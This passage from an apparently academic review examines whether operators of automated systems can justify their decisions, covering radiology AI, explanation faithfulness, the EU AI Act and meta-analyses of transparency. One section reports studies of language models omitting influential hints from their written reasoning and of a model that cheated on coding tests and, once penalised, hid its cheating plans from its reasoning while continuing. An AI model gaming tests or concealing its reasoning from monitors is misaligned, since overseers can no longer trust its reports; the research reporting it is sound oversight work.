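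It probably matters when operators learn that they must explain their decisions. Wilkins cites a review of experiments that did not involve automation. The review found that accountability helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know who their audience would be. An operator who learns of it only afterwards can no longer check anything before deciding, and has an incentive to find a reason that fits what she did.

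### Radiologists and results without reasons

Radiologists are accountable for their diagnoses whether or not an AI tool contributed to them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed three departments of a large US hospital that used AI tools to help diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and estimate children's bone age. The tools gave results without the underlying reasoning.

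In all three departments, the tools initially made radiologists less certain. A result often differed from the radiologist's first judgement without indicating which was wrong, and the radiologist could not question the tool as they could an experienced colleague who disagreed.

Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer consistently worked the AI's results into their final judgements. They related the AI's claims to their own knowledge and tried to reconcile the two, which Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation practices. This took considerable effort, and the radiologists were already overstretched. In the other two departments, radiologists regularly ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection.

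The lung specialists were better placed to justify their diagnoses because they had compared the AI's answer with what they knew, which they did without any explanation from the tool. This weakens the argument of *Critical Engagement* (2025), a paper on medical ethics, that designers should let medical staff see how an AI model reaches its recommendations so that they can engage with it critically. Seeing the reasoning might make engagement easier, but the lung specialists did not need it. If radiologists in the other two departments lacked time or motivation, they might also have ignored any reasons shown on the screen.

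The comparison can't establish whether explanations help, because the departments differed in their tools, diagnoses and ways of working, and none had a tool that explained its results. Engagement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a radiologist can reason carefully and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

### When the stated reason is false

Operators can give a false reason even if they read an explanation carefully and remember it perfectly, because the explanation may not match the system's actual reasoning. The drone operator who said the planner was avoiding a storm, when it was avoiding a gap in radio coverage, made no mistake herself.

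Suppose a display's explanations are faithful 70% of the time and operators repeat them correctly 90% of the time. A researcher who grades the operators' answers against the display will score them at 90%. But if the operators have no other source of information, only about 63% of their answers (0.7 × 0.9) will state the real reason. To measure this, the researcher needs a record of what caused each action, which is easy to get for a planner with written rules and much harder for a neural network.

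Language models make the problem more pressing because they can explain their answers fluently. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator could easily take this for a record of how they reached the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, tested whether the written reasoning is such a record. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

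Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so a detailed account was not evidence of a faithful one. Both models are now old, and the percentages could be quite different for current models. The method is still useful because it finds a cause by changing the input, without relying on the model's own account.

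Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment with a model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. When the researchers penalised it heavily for such reasoning, it learned to leave its plans to cheat out of its reasoning and kept cheating. Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model's behaviour had improved.

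Designers of explanation displays could cause a milder version of the same problem if they keep the explanations that users find most convincing and discard the awkward ones. Choosing explanations this way does not favour those that give the true cause of the system's action.

Neither company's experiment included operators, but people do not seem to resist false explanations well. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that people changed their beliefs about misinformation more often after reading deceptive explanations from a language model than after reading honest ones. Those explanations were misleading about the world. An unfaithful explanation, which is misleading about the system, may be even harder to catch, because a reader usually can't look up why a model gave its answer the way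 she can look up a news story.

The drone operator could defend her decision even with a false account of the system's reason, because the northern route met the safety rules. She would go wrong only if she relied on the storm explanation, for example by telling the next shift that the route would be clear once the weather improved. Operators are therefore safer when they base their decisions on facts they can check separately and treat the system's stated reason as a suggestion about where to look.

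### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act deals separately with the people who oversee an AI system and the people its decisions affect. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, notice faults, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the danger of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

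These requirements mostly concern understanding and control. Article 14 does not require overseers to write down why they accepted a recommendation. A provider could present operators' good quiz scores, or evidence that they reject bad advice, without showing that an operator could explain a particular decision.

Article 86 comes closer to requiring an explanation of a decision. It covers decisions that a deployer (an organisation that uses a high-risk system) makes based on the system's output. A person may ask for an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

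A bank that refuses someone a loan could owe such an explanation. Staff who had only a table like the one in Chromik's experiment could say which facts raised the applicant's risk score, but they would also need to know how much the score counted in the decision and whether anyone had reviewed it.

Article 86 does not cover the work of many operators in this field. It applies to the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, except those for critical infrastructure. It also does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

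Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 kept its original date. But it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which were also postponed, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

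## What reviews and meta-analyses find

Most of these experiments are too small to settle much alone, so reviewers have tried to combine them. The simplest way is to count how many found a statistically significant benefit. This works badly with small studies because it counts a non-significant result as "no effect". If a display improved scores by 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment with 20 people in each of two groups would detect the benefit only about 15% of the time, and a reviewer who counted such results would conclude that the display usually fails.

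A meta-analysis puts the results on a common scale and averages them. The usual scale is Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average scores with and without the display, and s is the standard deviation of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A meta-analysis averages the effects across studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Many also use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and estimates by how much.

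A prediction interval uses the estimated variation in true effects to give a range for the effect in a new, similar setting. Suppose ten experiments on an explanation display have an average d of 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.7, and the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.35. The prediction interval then runs from about −0.5 to 1.3. The display almost certainly helps on average, but it could still make operators perform worse in a new control room.

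### Explanations help more when people learn the outcome

The most recent pooled analysis suggests that explanations are useful mainly when people learn the right answer afterwards. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had combined in 2024. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. Vaccaro's team had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, and that explanations didn't change this.

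Only ten of the 74 studies had conditions that gave people feedback on the outcome. Berger and colleagues found that when people had both explanations and feedback, the human-AI combination outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by about 0.30 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48) on a scale very similar to Cohen's d. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). Feedback made no clear difference without explanations.

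This makes sense, because someone who sees the AI's reasons and then the right answer can learn which reasons tend to come with mistakes. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and the 24 results with both features come from at most ten studies, which may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers adjusted for each of the other study characteristics that Vaccaro's team examined, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they still describe their results as correlational and call for experiments.

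In this comparison, an explanation that raises a person's accuracy from 70% to 80% still counts as a negative result if the AI alone would have reached 85%. The figure of −0.31 therefore doesn't mean that explanations made people's decisions worse.

If feedback matters this much, laboratory results may be too optimistic about some jobs. In the Western Australian vehicle experiments, students learned after every mission whether they and the Recommender had been right. An operator who lets a drone take a detour usually never finds out what would have happened on the direct route.

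Another pooled analysis by Tatasciore and colleagues, published in 2025, covered six experiments on that vehicle task. With the fuller display, students again accepted more good advice but did not reliably reject more bad advice. They also trusted the aid more and rated it as more usable.

The six experiments used nearly the same task and displays, so the meaning of their average is clear. The researchers also included their own disappointing results, which protects against the usual bias toward publishing successes. However, the analysis covers one task from one research group, so it provides little evidence for designers working on ships or power plants.

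### Two meta-analyses with different answers

Two broader meta-analyses from 2023 seem to contradict each other. Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and increased people's awareness and their dependence on the automation. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that ten comparable studies were not enough to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

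Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, sets out her methods and compares her review with others, including Sargent's.

| | Sargent, Walters and Wickens | Rajabiyazdi |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 81 | 46 eligible experiments, with ten studies in this comparison |
| Basis for grouping studies | Not specified, according to Rajabiyazdi | How many types of information the display added |
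| Outcomes combined | Several, including accuracy, speed and awareness | Task performance |
| Result | Benefits on average | No firm conclusion about the average |

Rajabiyazdi included only randomised controlled trials set in uncertain situations where people were vulnerable to a bad outcome. Each trial also had to fit one of three comparisons she had defined in advance, in which the fuller display added one type of information (such as the agent's reasoning), two types, or more than two. Ten studies fit the first comparison.

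That rule probably explains part of the disagreement. Adding one type of information may have little effect, especially if the display already showed several others. A review without that rule can also include experiments that compared a nearly bare screen with a very full one, where we would expect a larger effect.

With ten studies, a moderate average benefit can easily have a confidence interval that includes zero. Rajabiyazdi's result is therefore compatible with a real benefit from transparency.

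The two analyses also measured different things. "Task performance" can mean choosing correctly, finishing quickly or noticing events, and a display may help with one of these but not another. Sargent's team also found that people depended more on automation when it was transparent, so some of the large benefit to accuracy could come from people agreeing more readily with aids that were usually right.

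Rajabiyazdi calculated each effect from the study's design, sample size and test statistic, then averaged the effects with a random-effects model. She could not use some studies because they were poorly reported. When she presented the work, she had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so correcting for this bias would normally lower the average. The bias would be a bigger problem if she had found large benefits, but her conclusion was cautious.

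Her ten studies also differed from one another. Eight required the same level of skill from participants, but some gave people one task while others gave them two or more at once. Results could also vary with the reliability of the automation. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, reports a trend in which transparency helps most when automation is less reliable. If that trend holds, an average effect across studies depends partly on how often the researchers programmed their aids to be wrong.

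Rajabiyazdi concludes that there is little evidence that transparency is a generalisable principle. She uses a prediction interval because her claim is mostly about the effect in a new system rather than the average effect. Both analyses could be right if transparency usually helps but its effect varies too much for designers to count on it in a new system.

### Nine studies that measured awareness

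Results on situation awareness are harder to pool. Rajabiyazdi found 12 experiments that measured it but had not yet combined them. The most detailed account is still *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, in which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 controlled studies. They started with 1,575 papers published between 2000 and January 2021, and kept experiments in safety-critical fields that compared more transparent automation with less transparent automation. They did not pool the effects because reporting was too uneven.

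Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Some results showed an improvement and the others showed no effect. The written discussion names the measure for only some of the experiments, and the table marks the rest as "not specified".

| Task | Operator's role | Awareness measure | Result with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning helicopter and drone missions | Answering proposals | SAGAT and SART | Improved on SAGAT, no effect on SART |
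| Running a nuclear plant (three experiments) | Supervising | SART in the first two, a process overview measure in the third | No effect, improved, no effect |
| Managing several drones (first study) | Supervising | Not specified | Improved |
| Managing several drones (second study) | Supervising | Not specified | Improved |
| Guiding a robot along a track | Supervising | Not specified | No effect |
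| Watching a robot squad member, 2015 | Monitoring | Not specified | No effect |
| Watching a robot squad member, 2017 | Monitoring | Quiz during pauses | Improved at levels 2 and 3 |
| Watching a robot squad member, with its deeper logic | Monitoring | Not specified | No effect |
| Watching a self-driving vehicle | Monitoring | Not specified | No effect |

The helicopter study gives the clearest evidence that the kind of measure affects the result, because the same people improved on the quiz but not in their self-ratings. But the kind of measure doesn't explain all the differences, since the nuclear crews used SART in two experiments and reported better awareness in only one.

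The difference seems to have come from what the crews were told. In the first nuclear experiment, the feedback covered only what the automation was doing or what equipment had failed. In the second, some crews also heard why, and they rated their awareness higher than crews who heard only what had failed or heard nothing. This is unusually direct evidence from licensed operators about the effect of adding a reason, but it relies on self-ratings, so the crews may have felt better informed without understanding more.

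A "more transparent" version of a system can add very little, as with the robot on the track. In the basic version, the robot announced that it saw an obstacle and was therefore turning. In the more transparent version, it added that it was turning to avoid a collision. Most people would have guessed that, so it isn't surprising that their awareness stayed the same.

The eight studies give little evidence that the operator's role affects the results. Three of the four supervising studies found an improvement in at least one experiment, compared with one of the four monitoring studies. Role could matter, because people who may have to intervene have more reason to study the display. But a split this uneven would occur about half the time even if role made no difference, and counting the three nuclear experiments separately lowers the supervising result to three improvements in six. In the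 later experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues, the 34 navigators had better awareness with fuller displays even though they only interpreted traffic situations.

Only one study measured awareness when people answered proposals, and its two measures gave conflicting results. The reviewers say in their discussion that this is too little evidence to draw a conclusion. Yet their abstract describes a promising effect on awareness and performance, both for people who answer proposals and for people who supervise. For the first group, the evidence supports only the effect on performance.

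The evidence on accuracy is stronger, though it also has gaps. Several studies found that people judged proposals more accurately when the automation was more transparent, and the reviewers found none in which accuracy fell. However, they seem to count a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others as a success, even though a fuller display in that experiment lowered both sensitivity and correct rejections. When an experiment compares several displays, one increase in detail can help and the next can harm, and a table that gives each study one arrow hides this. The nuclear crews also noticed fewer process deviations and made fewer checks when an agent ran the plant and separate displays showed what it was doing.

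The sample is also narrow. About half of the 17 studies had a military setting, and 12 used participants without expertise in the work being simulated. Four used suitable experts, but in two of those the experts were ordinary car drivers. The smallest study had ten participants.

### What "transparency" means from one study to the next

Averages are hard to interpret when the word "transparent" covers such different things. In the studies that van de Merwe's team reviewed, a transparent drone showed its past and future flight path, or told the operator in plain English what it could do without help. A transparent robot showed an icon for what it was trying to save. An automated wingman announced that it intended to support the pilot. This announcement lowered pilots' workload but gave no reason for any particular action.

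Researchers also divide up the information differently even when they use the same theory. The squad-member project showed predictions and uncertainty on separate displays, so people could benefit from one without the other. Tatasciore's group went from roughly SAT level 1 to all three levels in a single step, so an improvement in the vehicle task could come from the reasoning, the predictions or both. A meta-analysis that records only "low" and "high" transparency will treat the two designs as the same.

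In five early experiments that Bhaskara examined, information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in two of them further information made it worse. In Mercado's experiment, participants trusted the agent more only when the display included uncertainty. In the squad-member experiment, people's trust rose when they saw the robot's reasoning, but not when the display added uncertainty. Participants in an experiment by Stowers and others found the system less usable when it showed uncertainty, while Mercado's participants found the system more usable with the fuller displays.

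Bhaskara suggests that too much information may overwhelm operators. The experiments can't establish this, because researchers usually add information in layers, with uncertainty last. All 17 studies in the later review used displays that were cumulative in some way. If performance falls when uncertainty is added, the cause may be the total amount of information on the screen or the uncertainty information in particular. A researcher could separate the two by showing some people the uncertainty without the reasoning.

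### Justification is missing from the reviews

None of these reviews includes justification as an outcome. They combine results on awareness, workload, trust, usability, speed and decision quality, but not on whether operators can give good reasons for their commands or correctly explain why a system acted. Level 3 awareness includes some predictions about the system, but mixes them with predictions about the situation, such as when a robot's battery will run low. Nobody has pooled results from studies that ask people to predict what a system would do in a new case.

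One reason is that reviewers look for the outcomes that researchers usually record. Van de Merwe's team searched for papers with keywords such as "human performance", "situation awareness" and "workload". They also limited the review to safety-critical work, giving explanations of loan decisions as an example of what they excluded. They would therefore have excluded an experiment like Chromik's, in which people wrote their own accounts of a loan program, regardless of how well the researchers had scored the accounts.

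The studies also share few outcomes that a meta-analysis could pool. Anderson's team graded people's descriptions of a game-playing agent, while the accountability experiments mostly counted errors. Converting both to Cohen's d would put them on the same scale, but the average would have no clear meaning, because describing an agent's general strategy and making fewer errors are different outcomes.

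A future review would also need to record whether each explanation was faithful. The larger reviews grouped experiments by factors such as the operator's task and the amount of information on the screen. Under this grouping, a display that gives a reason for an action counts as more transparent than one that doesn't, whether the reason is the true cause or a plausible invention.
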